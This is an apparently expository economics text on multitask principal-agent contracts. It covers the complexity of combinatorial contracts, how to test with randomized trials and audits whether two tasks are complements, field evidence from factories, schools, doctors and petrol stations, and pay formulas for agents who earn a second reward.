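An agent who is only just willing to do everything may stop altogether if conditions change slightly. In the first example, if the cost of each action rises from 0.1 to 0.11, both actions cost 0.22, but a share of 0.25 brings the agent only 0.2. The agent drops both, and the chance of success falls from 0.8 to zero. With the substitutes above, an agent given a share of 0.5 to take both actions would drop only one after the same cost increase, and the chance of success would fall to 0.6.

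Bond and Gomes (2009), in *Multitask principal-agent problems*, find that the best contracts are generally fragile in this way when an agent has several tasks, such as a manager overseeing several projects. Small changes in the underlying conditions can make the agent's effort collapse. The tasks in their model may be complements or substitutes, so the problem can arise even without natural complementarity. A contract can also make tasks complementary. Balmaceda describes a 2001 model by Laux in which the tasks are independent and each has its own measure, but the best contract pays a bonus only if every task succeeds. Effort on one task is then wasted unless the others succeed too, so the agent treats the tasks as complements.

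Balmaceda argues that a principal who knows this may still choose not to pay a little extra for safety, because the extra pay is a definite cost, while the shock may be very unlikely. In the example, a share of 0.275 would keep the agent working even if the costs rose to 0.11, and would leave the principal with 0.58 instead of 0.6. The higher share is worth paying if the chance of the rise is greater than one in thirty. Few employers know their workers' costs to within 10%, so an employer with complementary tasks should probably pay more than the calculated minimum.

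### Finding the best share for one agent

It is easy to list everything an agent might do with two actions, but thirty actions can be combined in more than a billion ways. Computer scientists have studied this problem since *Combinatorial Contracts* (Dütting, Ezra and colleagues, 2021) introduced a model in which an agent picks any set of actions from a list and the principal pays for the result. Bhaskar, Pyne and Saxena (2026) note in *Contracts with Cooperating Principals* that the main difference from Holmström and Milgrom's model is that this agent makes a yes-or-no choice about each action instead of choosing a continuous amount of each effort.

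In the standard version, the project succeeds or fails and the contract is a single number, the agent's share of the prize. The set of actions the agent chooses changes only at certain *critical values* of the share. Between two critical values, a higher share doesn't change what the agent does, so the best share is always a critical value. According to Feldman's (2025) survey, *Combinatorial Contract Design*, a fast method for finding the best share needs a quick way to work out what the agent will do at a given share, and a number of critical values that doesn't grow too quickly with the number of actions.

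Complements meet both conditions. The reward is then called *supermodular*, meaning that an action adds at least as much to the chance of success when the agent is already doing more of the others. *Combinatorial Contracts Beyond Gross Substitutes* (2023) and *On Supermodular Contracts and Dense Subgraphs* (Deo-Campo Vuong, Dughmi and colleagues, 2023) both give fast methods for finding the best contract in this case. The first paper also allows complements in cost, where each action adds less cost as the agent does more of the others.

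As the share rises, the agent adds actions and never drops one, so the agent's chosen sets are nested. Suppose the agent did drop some actions when the share rose. At the lower share, those actions were worth doing alongside the ones the agent kept. At the higher share, the agent earns more for any increase in the chance of success and still does all the kept actions, perhaps along with new ones that make the dropped ones more useful. The dropped actions must then still be worth doing, so the agent would not have dropped them. The agent therefore adds at least one action at each critical value, and a job with 30 actions has at most 30 critical values.

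A simple procedure finds the critical values of the agent's share. In the example with unequal actions, the agent does nothing at a share of 0 and takes both actions at a share of 1. These choices are equally good for the agent at a share of 0.3, but action A alone is better there, so the next step is to compare A with each of them. The agent is indifferent between nothing and A at 0.1, and between A and both at 0.5. No other set of actions is better for the agent at either share, so these are the critical values. The principal keeps 0.36 at a share of 0.1 and 0.4 at a share of 0.5, and should offer 0.5.

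When actions are substitutes rather than complements, raising the agent's share can lead the agent to drop an action and later resume it. In an example from Feldman's survey with three actions, the agent takes action 1 at a share of 0.05, replaces it with action 2 at 0.1, takes up action 1 again at 0.25, and adds action 3 at 0.5. The principal does best with a share of 0.1. The actions in this example are *gross substitutes*, meaning that making some actions more expensive never leads the agent to drop an action whose own price has not changed. Dütting and colleagues showed that for gross substitutes the number of critical values grows at most with the square of the number of actions, and that the principal can find the best contract quickly.

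For substitutes in general, where the only requirement is that each action adds less as the agent does more, finding the best contract is NP-hard. This means no fast method exists unless P = NP, which is an open question. In some cases, for every possible set of actions there is a share at which the agent would choose it. Unless P = NP, a fast method that can look up only the chance of success for each set cannot guarantee even a fixed fraction of the best profit.

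Real jobs often mix substitutes and complements. In *Combinatorial Contracts Through Demand Types*, Baldwin, Dütting and colleagues (2026) describe a broad class in which any pair of actions may be substitutes and any group may be complements. The class includes gross substitutes and supermodular rewards, and the number of critical values still grows at most with the square of the number of actions. They also give fast methods for some mixed cases. One is a job whose actions fall into two groups, with substitutes inside each group and complements across them. For example, there may be several ways to design a building and several ways to construct it. They conjecture that, under mild assumptions, no broader class keeps the number of critical values manageable.

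All these methods assume that the principal knows the chance of success for every set of actions, which few employers do. Computing time is rarely an obstacle, since an ordinary job with five tasks has only 32 possible sets. The nesting result is useful even when these chances are unknown. If the actions are complements and the agent's pay depends on their joint result, a larger share will never lead the agent to drop a useful action, but it can if the actions are substitutes.

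### Several agents

Complements become the hard case when there are several agents. Suppose each of many agents either works or doesn't, and the principal pays each a share of the prize. An agent will keep working only if their share is at least their cost of working divided by the drop in the chance of success if they stopped.

Deo-Campo Vuong and colleagues show that with complements, no fast method can guarantee any fraction of the best profit, however small, unless P = NP. They represent agents as points in a network, where each link between two working agents adds to the chance of success. In the cases they construct, the principal can make a profit only if the network contains a group of a certain size in which every agent is linked to every other. Finding such a group is a classic hard problem. A method that guaranteed even a millionth of the best profit would reveal whether a profit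 was possible, and so whether the group existed.

The problem is easier when the agents' work is substitutable, because the principal can settle for a team that is good but not the best. Feldman, Schlesinger and Shani (2026), in *Settling the Complexity Landscape of Multi-Agent Contracts with Binary Actions*, give a method that guarantees at least 1/6.128 of the best profit, or about 16%, using only the chances of success. The earlier guarantee was 1/642.7. If the method can also look up the best team at any set of prices for the agents' work, the guarantee rises to about 30%. They also show that even with gross substitutes, no fast method can get arbitrarily close to the best profit unless P = NP, which settles a question Feldman's survey had left open a year earlier. For one class of rewards that allows some complementarity and is easy with a single agent, they show that any fast method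 can fall short by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of agents.

These results left open whether complements make good contracts hard to compute only when the team is large. Ezra, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Complexity in Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts*, show that the difficulty arises even with two agents if each has many actions to choose from. Again, no fast method can guarantee any fraction of the best profit unless P = NP.

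Nesting still holds if the principal raises one agent's share and leaves the other's alone. Both agents then only add actions, so the outcome changes at most as many times as there are actions. But if the principal raises one share while lowering the other, some actions become more attractive and others less so, and the agents' choices no longer form a single growing sequence. Ezra and colleagues construct cases in which the number of contracts worth considering grows faster than any fixed power of the number of actions, even though the total paid to the two agents stays the same.

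This impossibility matters less for a small team. It concerns guarantees stated as a fraction of the best profit, which are very demanding when that profit may be zero. Ezra and colleagues also show that, for complements and a fixed number of agents, a principal can quickly find a contract whose profit is within any chosen amount of the best by trying a fine enough grid of shares. If success is worth 1 and the best contract would earn 0.5, getting within 0.01 of it means losing at most 2% of the profit.

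## Testing whether two tasks are complements

Equation (7) uses the second derivatives of the worker's cost function, C₁₁, C₁₂ and C₂₂, in only two combinations. An employer can't observe the derivatives directly, but can estimate both combinations by changing the pay for the measured task and recording how the measured and the unmeasured work change.

### Two numbers in place of a cost function

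The first number, ρ, is the change in the unmeasured task for each extra unit of the measured one. In the two-task model, ρ equals −C₁₂/C₂₂, which is positive for complements in cost and negative for substitutes. The second number is the extra amount of the measured task that the agent does for each unit increase in the pay rate, which equals 1/S. From here on, β stands for this response and no longer for the fixed wage, which plays no part in choosing the rate. Equation (7) then becomes

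**α = (B₁ + ρB₂) / (1 + rσ²/β)**

Holmström and Milgrom show that, for any number of tasks, the matrix of the agent's responses to the pay rates is the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) derive the two-task responses in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* and then measure them in Chinese factories.

If a job has several unmeasured tasks, each has its own ρ. The numerator is then B₁ plus each task's ρ times its value.

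### Running the trial

1. List everything the job should produce, including the parts nobody measures. Leaving a task off the list amounts to assuming that pay has no effect on it.
2. Choose an audit for each unmeasured task, such as an inspection of a random sample of finished work. The results should be in units that the employer can put a value on.
3. Draw lots to decide which agents get a higher rate for the measured task. Give both groups the same letters, visits and equipment.
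4. Audit both groups in the same way, and do not pay for the audited results.
5. Divide the difference in measured work by the difference in the pay rate to get β. Divide the difference in audited work by the difference in measured work to get ρ.

Suppose an employer raises the pay rate by 0.2 for half the staff. Compared with the other half, they do 0.25 units more of the measured task, and inspectors find 0.10 units more of the unmeasured one. Then β is 0.25/0.2 = 1.25 and ρ is 0.10/0.25 = 0.4. With B₁ = B₂ = rσ² = 1, the best pay rate is 1.4/1.8, or 0.78. The table compares this case with two other possible inspection results, keeping β at 1.25.

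| Change in audited task | ρ | Best pay rate | Rise in surplus over a fixed wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.10 | 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| −0.10 | −0.4 | 0.33 | 0.13 |

Getting the sign of ρ right matters more than getting its exact size. An employer who skipped the audit and assumed that ρ was zero would choose 0.56. If ρ is really 0.4, the employer loses only about 8% of the possible rise in surplus. Choosing 0.78 when ρ is really −0.4 is much worse, because surplus is then 0.10 lower than under a fixed wage.

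*Incentive Alignment and Effort Provision in Multitask Contracts* (Nuño-Ledesma, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which people acted as agents under contracts that were either correct in theory or distorted. Contracts with weaker incentives than the theory recommends seemed to do less harm than expected when the performance measure was well aligned with quality.

ρ is harder to estimate precisely than β because it depends on the audit as well as the measured results. If the audited difference of 0.10 has a margin of error of ±0.10, ρ could be anywhere from 0 to 0.8. The best rate could then be anywhere from 0.56 to 1, even if the employer knew β exactly. The trial needs enough workers to estimate the difference on the audited task precisely, which may be many more than the measured task requires.

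Agents may also respond differently from one another. To set a single rate for everyone, the employer should divide the average change in the audited task by the average change in the measured one, though these averages can hide important differences. In a review of earlier work, Hong and colleagues describe an experiment by Fryer and Holden in which paying students for academic performance harmed the unpaid work of low achievers but not that of high achievers.

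### What the calculation assumes

The employer can't get B₁, B₂, r or σ² from the trial. The employer has to judge what each kind of work is worth, and can estimate σ² from how much an agent's results vary while the contract stays the same.

Risk aversion is harder to estimate, but it may matter little if the bonus is small. Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, tested bonuses that averaged about 3% of pay for teachers in India. They calculated that the risk cost a teacher the equivalent of at most 0.1% of base pay if the coefficient of risk aversion was 2, and 0.22% if it was 5. With so little risk, the best rate depends mainly on the numerator of the formula, and therefore on ρ.

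The formula also assumes that β and ρ stay the same as the pay rate changes. Even if they don't, the trial can show whether a small increase is worthwhile. Starting from a rate of α, an increase raises the surplus if

β(B₁ + ρB₂ − α) > rσ²α

If the employer in the example currently pays 0.4, the left side is 1.25 and the right side is 0.4, so the rate should go up. But a trial comparing 0.4 with 0.6 provides no direct evidence about 0.78, so a cautious employer would move to 0.6 and run another trial from there.

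A new rate can leave agents better or worse off, so the employer may need to adjust the fixed wage too. In *A/B Contracts*, Georgiadis and Powell use a comparison of two contracts to calculate an improved one. In data from an earlier experiment, agents' expected utility under the improved contract ranged from 3% below to 7% above its previous level.

The agents must also be doing some of the unmeasured task when the trial begins. If they are doing none, a higher rate can't reduce it, and substitutes will look like independent tasks.

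Another assumption is that agents understand the contract well enough to stop where the marginal cost of effort equals the pay rate. Abeler, Huffman and Raymond (2025), in *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality, and Effort Provision*, found that workers overlook some features of complicated incentives, which in their setting led them to work more than a fully rational worker would. An employer would still measure the true responses to such a contract, but the last unit of effort would cost the agent more than the pay rate, so the formula would understate the cost of the extra work. A simple contract is therefore better for the trial.

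A short trial can miss slow effects. A worker may rush for three days but not for a year, and a neglected machine may run well for months before it breaks down.

### Factory work with a secret audit

The trial by Hong and colleagues comes closest to this procedure. They studied 126 workers at five factories in Fujian, China, who packed or finished clocks, alarms and GPS accessories, or assembled small clock parts. The employers counted each worker's output but inspected no more than 5% of the items and did not record who had made them. The researchers hired inspectors to secretly check every item and count each worker's mistakes.

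The researchers ran nine sessions, typically lasting three days. After a baseline round, half the workers received a letter offering a bonus for every unit above an hourly target, while the others received a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. The two groups then switched. The bonuses were generous, at about 40% of base pay.

Compared with the encouraging letter, the bonus raised hourly output by 16.2% and the defect rate by 72.4%. The workers treated quantity and quality as substitutes, so ρ was negative.

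The encouraging letter alone raised output by 9.4% over the baseline. An employer who compared output before and after the bonus would have credited the bonus with the entire 25.6% increase. Giving both groups the same attention, as in step 3, avoids this error.

How much a 72% rise in the defect rate matters depends on how common defects were at the start and how much each one costs. Suppose a worker used to make 100 items, 2 of them defective. With the bonus, the worker would make about 116 items, 4 of them defective. The firm gains 16 items and has 2 more defects, so it comes out ahead unless each defect costs at least as much as 8 items are worth. That seems unlikely for a wall clock but could easily be true for a fire alarm.

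The results differed between factories. Workers on a flat hourly wage raised their output by 29.0% and their defect rate by 97.0%. Workers who already earned piece rates raised their output by only 3.7%, with no statistically significant change in defects. The journal version of the study, by Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018), also reports a significant loss of quality only for workers on flat pay.

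This is consistent with marginal cost rising more steeply as people work harder, since the piece-rate workers were probably already close to their limit. However, the researchers could not assign the form of base pay at random. Three factories had chosen flat wages and two had chosen piece rates, so differences in products or staff could also explain the gap. The main comparison doesn't have this problem, because every worker received both the bonus and the encouraging letter.

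The audit can't show whether a worker has stopped checking for mistakes or whether their hands slip at higher speed. Hong and colleagues point out that their theory makes the same prediction in both cases. The distinction doesn't affect the pay formula either, because ρ includes both effects.

### Why a visible audit can hide substitution

Many earlier studies found little or no loss of quality under piece rates. Hong and colleagues argue that this is often because the workers knew someone could see the quality of their work. In one well-known study, car windshield installers earned a piece rate that did not reward quality directly, but they had to replace any faulty installation at their own expense.

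Hossain and List had tested a similar bonus in one of the same factories, on tasks whose quality the managers could observe, and found no sign that workers sacrificed quality for quantity. In another study, an economics journal paid referees to submit reports on time, and they worked faster. Their recommendations to the editor, who knew their identities, were as good as before, but their reports to the authors, who did not, became slightly shorter.

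An agent may therefore put effort into an unpaid task in the hope of a later reward. Fehr and Schmidt studied this in *Fairness and Incentives in a Multitask Principal-Agent Model*, a laboratory experiment with two tasks, only one of which could be part of a binding contract. Principals could offer a piece rate for that task or promise a voluntary bonus. Almost all agents on piece rates concentrated on the paid task and disregarded the other. Agents promised a bonus put high effort into both tasks, and many principals rewarded them well, although a purely selfish principal would have paid no bonus.

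This experiment is evidence about how people respond to contracts, but it can't show whether the tasks in an ordinary job are complements. It suggests that announcing an audit could change the result of a trial. If agents think a manager will remember the audit when deciding promotions, they have a reason to keep working on the unpaid task, and tasks that are substitutes may look independent or even complementary.

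The audit should therefore match the conditions workers will face after the trial. If the employer plans to keep inspecting quality openly, an open audit gives the right value of ρ. If the inspectors will leave when the trial ends, workers should not notice the audit.

### School subjects that earn no bonus

The Indian trial produced the opposite result from the Chinese one. Muralidharan and Sundararaman randomly assigned 300 government primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh to three groups of 100, with bonuses for individual teachers in the first, bonuses shared by the whole school in the second, and no bonus in the third. The bonuses paid teachers 500 rupees for each percentage point of improvement in their students' average maths and language scores, beyond a threshold of 5% in the first year. Teachers earned nothing for science or social studies, which the researchers tested separately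 in grades 3 to 5.

After two years, students in the bonus schools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in maths and 0.17 higher in language. The average gain, 0.22, would move a median student up about 9 percentile points. These students also scored 0.11 standard deviations higher in science and 0.18 higher in social studies, which earned no bonus. Dividing the average gain in the unpaid subjects by the average gain in the paid ones gives a ρ of about two thirds. If the state values all four subjects equally, each unit of improvement in the paid subjects is worth about two thirds more once the gains in the unpaid subjects are counted.

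Better monitoring is an unlikely explanation, because all 300 schools received the same tests, feedback and unannounced visits. The researchers also compared the schools without bonuses to others that had none of this attention, and found no difference in scores. Selection is also unlikely, because teacher turnover was similar in all groups and weak students were no more likely to be missing from the tests in bonus schools.

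Skills that carry over between subjects are a more likely explanation. A child who reads better can also learn more from a science textbook. When Muralidharan and Sundararaman controlled for each student's progress in maths and language, attending a bonus school no longer predicted higher scores in science or social studies. They conclude that teachers did nothing different in the unpaid subjects and that the gains there came from students' progress in maths and especially language.

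The evidence does not quite rule out extra effort in the unpaid subjects. One teacher usually taught every subject to a class, so a teacher who worked harder in general would have raised all the scores. Progress in language would then partly reflect that general effort, and adjusting for that progress would hide any extra work on science.

For setting the pay rate, the distinction matters less than it might seem. Suppose each unit of improvement in the paid subjects adds k units to science scores even if the teacher puts no more effort into science. If c₁₂ and c₂₂ are the second derivatives of the teacher's cost of effort, then in terms of results

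ρ = k − c₁₂/c₂₂

The first term is the carry-over and the second is the change in the teacher's effort on science. In the Indian schools, k seems to have been large and the second term close to zero. The state gets better science results either way, so both terms belong in the formula. But a school system applying the result elsewhere would need to separate them. Better reading might not help much with music or sport, and ρ would then depend only on how the two tasks compete for the teacher's time and energy.

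The teachers also had time to spare. According to a national survey, a quarter of Indian primary teachers were absent on a given day, and fewer than half were actively teaching. The bonus did not improve attendance, but 16% of teachers in bonus schools said they held extra classes outside school hours, compared with 5% in the other schools. They were also about twice as likely to report setting extra homework and giving practice tests. Classes outside school hours don't take time away from science lessons. A bonus for teachers who already work the whole day might have a different effect.

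Another trial in Kenya had a less encouraging result. Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010), in *Teacher Incentives*, studied 100 primary schools, half of which took part in a two-year competition for prizes. Teachers at the winning schools received goods such as suits, tea sets and bed linen, worth 21% to 43% of a month's salary. The prizes depended on the whole school's government exam results, and students who didn't take the exams were given very low scores.

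By the second year, the score used to award prizes had risen by 0.22 standard deviations. About two thirds of this came from more enrolled students sitting the exam. Among those who took it, scores rose by about 0.14. The two groups of schools scored almost the same on a separate exam unconnected to the prizes. Teachers held more exam preparation sessions but did not improve their attendance or assign more homework.

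If the separate exam represents the unpaid task, the best estimate of ρ is about −0.1. The margin of error for the separate exam is so wide that, even if the gain on the paid exam were known exactly, ρ could be anywhere from about −1 to 0.8. If the tasks are equally valuable, the best pay rate would be zero at −1, and at 0.8 it would be much higher than for independent tasks. Glewwe and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out moderate gains in broader learning.

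The two school trials also checked different things. The Indian researchers tested other subjects, while the separate Kenyan exam covered English and maths again in a different format. In the second year, most of its questions required written answers, while the government exams were almost entirely multiple choice. The Kenyan comparison is therefore better evidence on whether the gains in the paid subjects were real than on whether teachers neglected other subjects.

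The Indian tests included questions that presented familiar material in unfamiliar ways, and students in bonus schools did better on these too. This suggests they learned the material well, but those questions also counted toward the bonuses. Neither trial measured curiosity or creative thinking, which opponents of test-based pay most fear losing.

### Doctors, and trials in which nothing changes

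Some trials can't show whether tasks are complements because the pay has no effect on the measured task. Muralidharan and Sundararaman mention two American experiments, in New York and Tennessee, in which performance pay for teachers did not improve students' results. If the measured task doesn't change, β is zero and ρ is zero divided by zero. Finding no change in the unpaid tasks then isn't evidence that the tasks are independent.

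A 2010 study of doctors' pay by Mullen, Frank and Rosenthal has the same problem. As Hong and colleagues summarize it, paying for the quality of care had no noticeable effect on either the rewarded or the unrewarded aspects. This doesn't show that performance pay is harmless to the rest of the job, because a larger payment that did change the rewarded care might also change the unrewarded care, in either direction.

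Newer evidence comes from family doctors in the UK. Their pay for managing chronic diseases is piecewise linear, so the reward for treating one more patient changes sharply at known points. Rodríguez-Lesmes and Vera-Hernández (2025), in *Multitasking, Two-part Contracts, and Bunching*, use these changes to test how the tasks interact. If the reward drops at one of these points, many doctors will stop at or near it, which economists call bunching. A change in the reward for one task can also affect the other tasks, and the direction of the effect depends on whether the tasks are complements or substitutes.

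In this study, some of the doctors' tasks were found to be complements and none substitutes. This is plausible for chronic diseases, since a patient who comes in for one check can have another during the same visit. This evidence is less direct than evidence from a randomized trial with a secret audit. The results come from the shape of an existing contract and the tasks it covers, and they may not apply to parts of a doctor's work that no one records, such as listening carefully to a patient.

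### Using differences between contracts to estimate hidden effort

An employer who has already used several contracts may be able to learn from the records. Comparing the agents' measured work with the benefit to the firm doesn't show how much each extra unit of work adds, because the measure contains errors and a higher score due to luck brings the firm no extra benefit (Zuo 2024, *Learning Under Moral Hazard with Instrumental Regression and Generalized Method of Moments*).

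Suppose half of a firm's agents supply 1 unit of effort under a low commission, and the other half supply 2 units under a high one. Each unit is worth $10 to the firm. The variance of effort is 0.25, and the error in measuring it has the same variance. Half of the variation in measured effort is therefore noise, so an ordinary regression would estimate the value of a unit at only $5.

The firm can correct this by comparing agents under the two contracts. On average, those with the high commission have a measured result 1 unit higher and bring in $10 more, which gives the right value of $10 per unit. The errors average out because they are unrelated to which contract an agent received. The contract is what statisticians call an *instrument*, a variable that changes the hidden effort but is unrelated to the errors.

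With two tasks, Zuo's method needs a noisy but unbiased measure of each, x₁ and x₂, and contracts in which the two pay rates vary separately. If y is the firm's benefit, the method chooses B₁ and B₂ so that

average of α₁(y − B₁x₁ − B₂x₂) = 0

average of α₂(y − B₁x₁ − B₂x₂) = 0

There are two equations for the two unknown values. If the firm changes the contract at random each time, the error in the estimates is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of observations, so halving the error takes about four times as much data.

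An employer who can vary only the pay for the measured task can't work out B₁ and B₂ separately, because this gives one equation with two unknowns. But the best pay rate depends on them only through B₁ + ρB₂, which equals the change in total benefit divided by the change in measured work. In the earlier example, measured work rose by 0.25 and unmeasured work by 0.10, each worth 1 per unit, so total benefit rose by 0.35. Dividing 0.35 by 0.25 gives 1.4, the same numerator as before.

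So an employer can sometimes do without the audit. A store's yearly profit may be too noisy to use for one manager's pay, but the employer could still measure the combined effect of a commission by averaging profit across hundreds of stores. Profit would have to reflect all the consequences the employer cares about, including later ones such as lost customers.

Zuo also shows that if multiplying all efforts by some factor multiplies the agent's cost by that factor to the power k, the best rate for each task is its value divided by k. With quadratic costs, for example, where k is 2, the principal should pay half of each task's value, however the tasks interact.

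Zuo's rule for setting pay differs from Holmström and Milgrom's because the two models make different assumptions. In Zuo's model, the principal can pay for every task, neither party minds risk, and there is no separate fixed wage through which the principal can recover the agent's gains. The agent dislikes all effort, so an unpaid task would get none unless it made the paid work easier. Zuo's estimation method is useful when some work can't be measured, but the rule for setting pay is not.

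The estimates are reliable only if the choice of contract is unrelated to luck or other influences on the results. If a company offers higher commissions in districts where it expects sales to boom, the estimated effect of the commission will include the boom. The contract must also affect the benefit only through the measured efforts. If a higher commission attracts more talented agents, the comparison remains valid as long as they only find the work easier and do more of it. It fails if each unit of their effort is also worth more, because Zuo assumes that a unit has the same value whoever supplies it.

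Experimenting with contracts means using some that turn out to be poor. Zuo describes a procedure that tries random contracts for a while and then keeps the one estimated to be best. For two tasks and 10,000 rounds of work, the experimental phase would last about 200 rounds. The total loss, compared with using the best contract from the start, grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds.

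The principal can avoid deliberate experiments by getting two measures of the same effort with independent errors, such as two customers' ratings of one driver, and using one as the instrument for the other. The errors are not independent if both customers mark the driver down because of the same traffic jam. If the agents' abilities are varied enough, the principal can use the best current estimate in every round, and the total loss grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

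## Setting pay when the other task already earns the agent something

Equation (7) assumes that the unmeasured task earns the agent nothing. In many jobs it earns something even though the principal doesn't pay for it. A waiter on commission for wine also collects tips for good service, and the person who runs a petrol station for an oil company may own the repair shop behind the pumps. The agent then has another reason to work on the unmeasured task, and the principal has to account for that reward when setting the rate for the measured one.

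### The formula with a second reward

Let α₁ be the rate the principal chooses to pay for each unit of the first task, and let α₂ be what the agent earns for each unit of the second, whoever pays it. B₂ now stands for the combined value of a unit of the second task to the principal and the agent, including whatever the agent keeps. If the station operator keeps all the profit from the repair shop and the oil company gets nothing from the shop, α₂ equals B₂.

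The agent now stops adding effort where

C₁ = α₁ and C₂ = α₂

Because α₂ stays fixed, both efforts respond to a higher α₁ as they did in equation (7). But the change in the second task is worth less than it was, because the last unit of that task now costs the agent α₂ instead of nothing. Each unit of the change is worth only B₂ − α₂, so the gain from a slightly higher rate is

[B₁ − α₁ − (B₂ − α₂)C₁₂/C₂₂]/S

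The agent's income now varies with the errors in both results. If σ₁₂ is the covariance of the two errors, a slightly higher α₁ raises the risk premium by r(σ₁²α₁ + σ₁₂α₂). At the best rate, gain and loss are equal:

**α₁ = [B₁ − (B₂ − α₂)C₁₂/C₂₂ − rσ₁₂α₂S] / (1 + rσ₁²S)**

When α₂ is zero, this formula becomes equation (7). It also agrees with Holmström and Milgrom's general formula, which gave a rate of 0.667 on each of two complementary tasks with equally noisy measures. Setting α₂ to 0.667 in the new formula gives α₁ = 0.667 as well.

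Complementarity in cost increases the numerator only through the part of the second task's value that the agent does not already receive. The table shows the best rate on the first task when C₁₁ = C₂₂ = B₁ = B₂ = rσ₁² = 1 and the covariance is zero.

| Reward already earned on second task (α₂) | Complements (C₁₂ = −0.5) | Independent (C₁₂ = 0) | Substitutes (C₁₂ = +0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.857 | 0.5 | 0.286 |
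| 0.5 | 0.714 | 0.5 | 0.429 |
| 1 | 0.571 | 0.5 | 0.571 |

When the tasks are complements, the best rate of pay for the first task falls as the agent's reward for the second grows, because the principal has less need to encourage the second task through the first. The best rate rises if the tasks are substitutes. For example, if selling wine takes time away from looking after the tables, a restaurant can pay a higher commission on wine when good tips keep the waiter attentive.

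In the bottom row, the agent already receives the full value of the second task and does the amount that is best for both sides. A small change in that amount changes its value and its cost equally, so it no longer matters which way the agent adjusts. The rate is 0.571 rather than 0.5 only because of S in the denominator.

Suppose α₂ is 1 and the tasks are substitutes. A principal who overlooked the second reward and used equation (7) would offer 0.286 instead of 0.571. This would lose 0.095 of a possible surplus of 0.381, or a quarter, before counting the risk on the second task. With complements, the principal would offer too much, 0.857, and lose the same amount from a surplus of 1.714, or about 6%.

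The second reward can also be too high. A waiter might earn tips by giving away the restaurant's drinks, so that α₂ is greater than B₂. Encouraging the second task then does harm, so complementarity becomes a reason to pay less for the first. If α₂ is 1.5, the best rate for complements is 0.429, below the rate for independent tasks.

An employer who has run the trial described in the previous section can use its two estimates, ρ and β, in the same way:

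α₁ = [B₁ + ρ(B₂ − α₂) − rσ₁₂α₂/β] / (1 + rσ₁²/β)

In that section's example, ρ was 0.4, β was 1.25 and the best rate was 0.78. If the agents already earn half the value of the second task and the errors are unrelated, the best rate is 0.67. The employer needs to estimate α₂, the reward agents already get from the second task, such as the extra tips that better service brings, and should leave that reward unchanged during the trial.

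### Petrol stations with a second business

*Multitask Agency and Contract Choice* (Slade, 1996) studies the case where the agent keeps everything the second task earns, using contracts between oil companies and their service stations in Vancouver. The station operators sold the company's petrol and often ran another business on the same site.

Oil companies use a few standard contracts, which economists rank by the strength of the operator's incentives. Lafontaine and Slade (2010), in *Inter-Firm Contracts*, describe a scale with company-owned stations at one end and independent dealers at the other. Slade's model predicts that the incentive to sell petrol is weaker when the station's second business is more complementary with petrol. As predicted, operators had stronger petrol incentives at stations with car repair, which is less complementary with selling petrol than a convenience store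 is.

This differs from Holmström and Milgrom's result, in which complementarity raises the best rate, because Slade's agent keeps all the returns from the second task, while theirs earns nothing from it. The usual reason to pay more for the first of two complementary tasks therefore does not apply in Slade's case.

That explains why complementarity might not raise the petrol rate, but not why it should lower it. In the table's bottom row, complements still have a higher rate than independent tasks, 0.571 against 0.5. Lafontaine and Slade (2007), reviewing the evidence in *Vertical Integration and Firm Boundaries*, explain the prediction by comparing complements with substitutes. If the two jobs are substitutes and petrol pays little, the operator will spend most of the day on the business that pays in full, so the oil company has to offer more for petrol. The operator would neglect petrol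 under the formula too, but the formula gives the same best rate for substitutes and complements of equal strength. Cost complementarity alone therefore does not produce the prediction when the values of the two tasks are constant.

### Which link lowers the petrol rate?

Slade's model links the two businesses through demand, risk and the cost of effort. Demand links them because the price of petrol affects how many customers the other business gets, and vice versa. Risk links them because their takings may rise and fall together. The cost of effort is the link in Holmström and Milgrom's formula.

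Shared risk can produce the prediction by itself. An operator who owns a convenience store already risks losing income when traffic is light. If light traffic also cuts petrol sales, a share of the petrol income adds to that risk. With rσ₁₂ = 0.5 and α₂ = 1, the best petrol rate falls from 0.5 to 0.25 when the tasks are independent in cost, and from 0.571 to 0.357 when they are complements. Repair income may depend less on passing traffic, which would allow a higher petrol rate.

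The model in Lafontaine and Slade's *Incentive and Strategic Contracting* has only this link, and the best rates in it are higher when the risks move in opposite directions. Their principal sets both rates and can lower each a little when the risks move together. A principal who can't change the reward for the second task has to make the whole adjustment on the first, which is why the fall here is so large.

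The effect of demand is harder to work out. If prices are fixed and better service at the pumps brings more people into the shop, the formula gives the same best petrol rate as before, because the operator already keeps the extra shop income. But Slade's demand link works through prices, and its effect could depend on who sets them.

The prediction can also follow from the cost of effort if extra petrol effort becomes less valuable as the operator does more of it. Suppose B₁ starts at 1 and falls by 0.5 for each unit of petrol effort above the unpaid level. With α₂ = 1 and no shared risk, the best petrol rate is 0.276 for complements, 0.4 for independent tasks and 0.552 for substitutes. The oil company gains less by paying for extra petrol effort when the tasks are complements, because the shop already gives the operator a reason to put effort into petrol, and more when they are substitutes,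 because the operator otherwise neglects the pumps.

Constant values are enough if both businesses compete with petrol for the operator's time and repair competes more. A mechanic under a car cannot serve at the pumps, whereas a shopkeeper can take the money for petrol and groceries at the same till. If C₁₂ is 0.5 for repair and 0.2 for the shop, for example, the best rate is 0.571 with repair and 0.510 with the shop.

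In a summary of the study, Slade lists the three links together and doesn't say which one produces the prediction. The later reviews don't separate them either. The Vancouver result is therefore evidence that a second business affects pay for the first, but it doesn't establish that effort costs are the reason.

### Other explanations for the petrol contracts

A single-task model might also explain the strong incentives at repair stations. If each unit of effort brings in η units of sales, the best share to give the agent is η²/(η² + rσ²). When rσ² = 1, raising η from 1 to 2 increases the share from 0.5 to 0.8. Lafontaine and Slade also list Slade's result on repair bays as evidence for this model, since a station that offers repairs depends more on its operator than one where a cashier sits in a kiosk.

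Shepard (1993), in *Contractual Form, Retail Price, and Asset Characteristics in Gasoline Retailing*, found a similar pattern in eastern Massachusetts. Oil companies chose contracts with strong incentives where a station's features made unobservable effort important, and kept more direct control where they could observe the effort that mattered. There too, stations with repair bays tended to have more independent operators.

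The one-task model has more trouble explaining the comparison between repair and convenience stores, because a store also needs a capable manager. But an oil company may find it easier to check a store's shelves than a mechanic's work. Stations also didn't get repair bays at random, and a company might have planned the site, the second business and the contract together.

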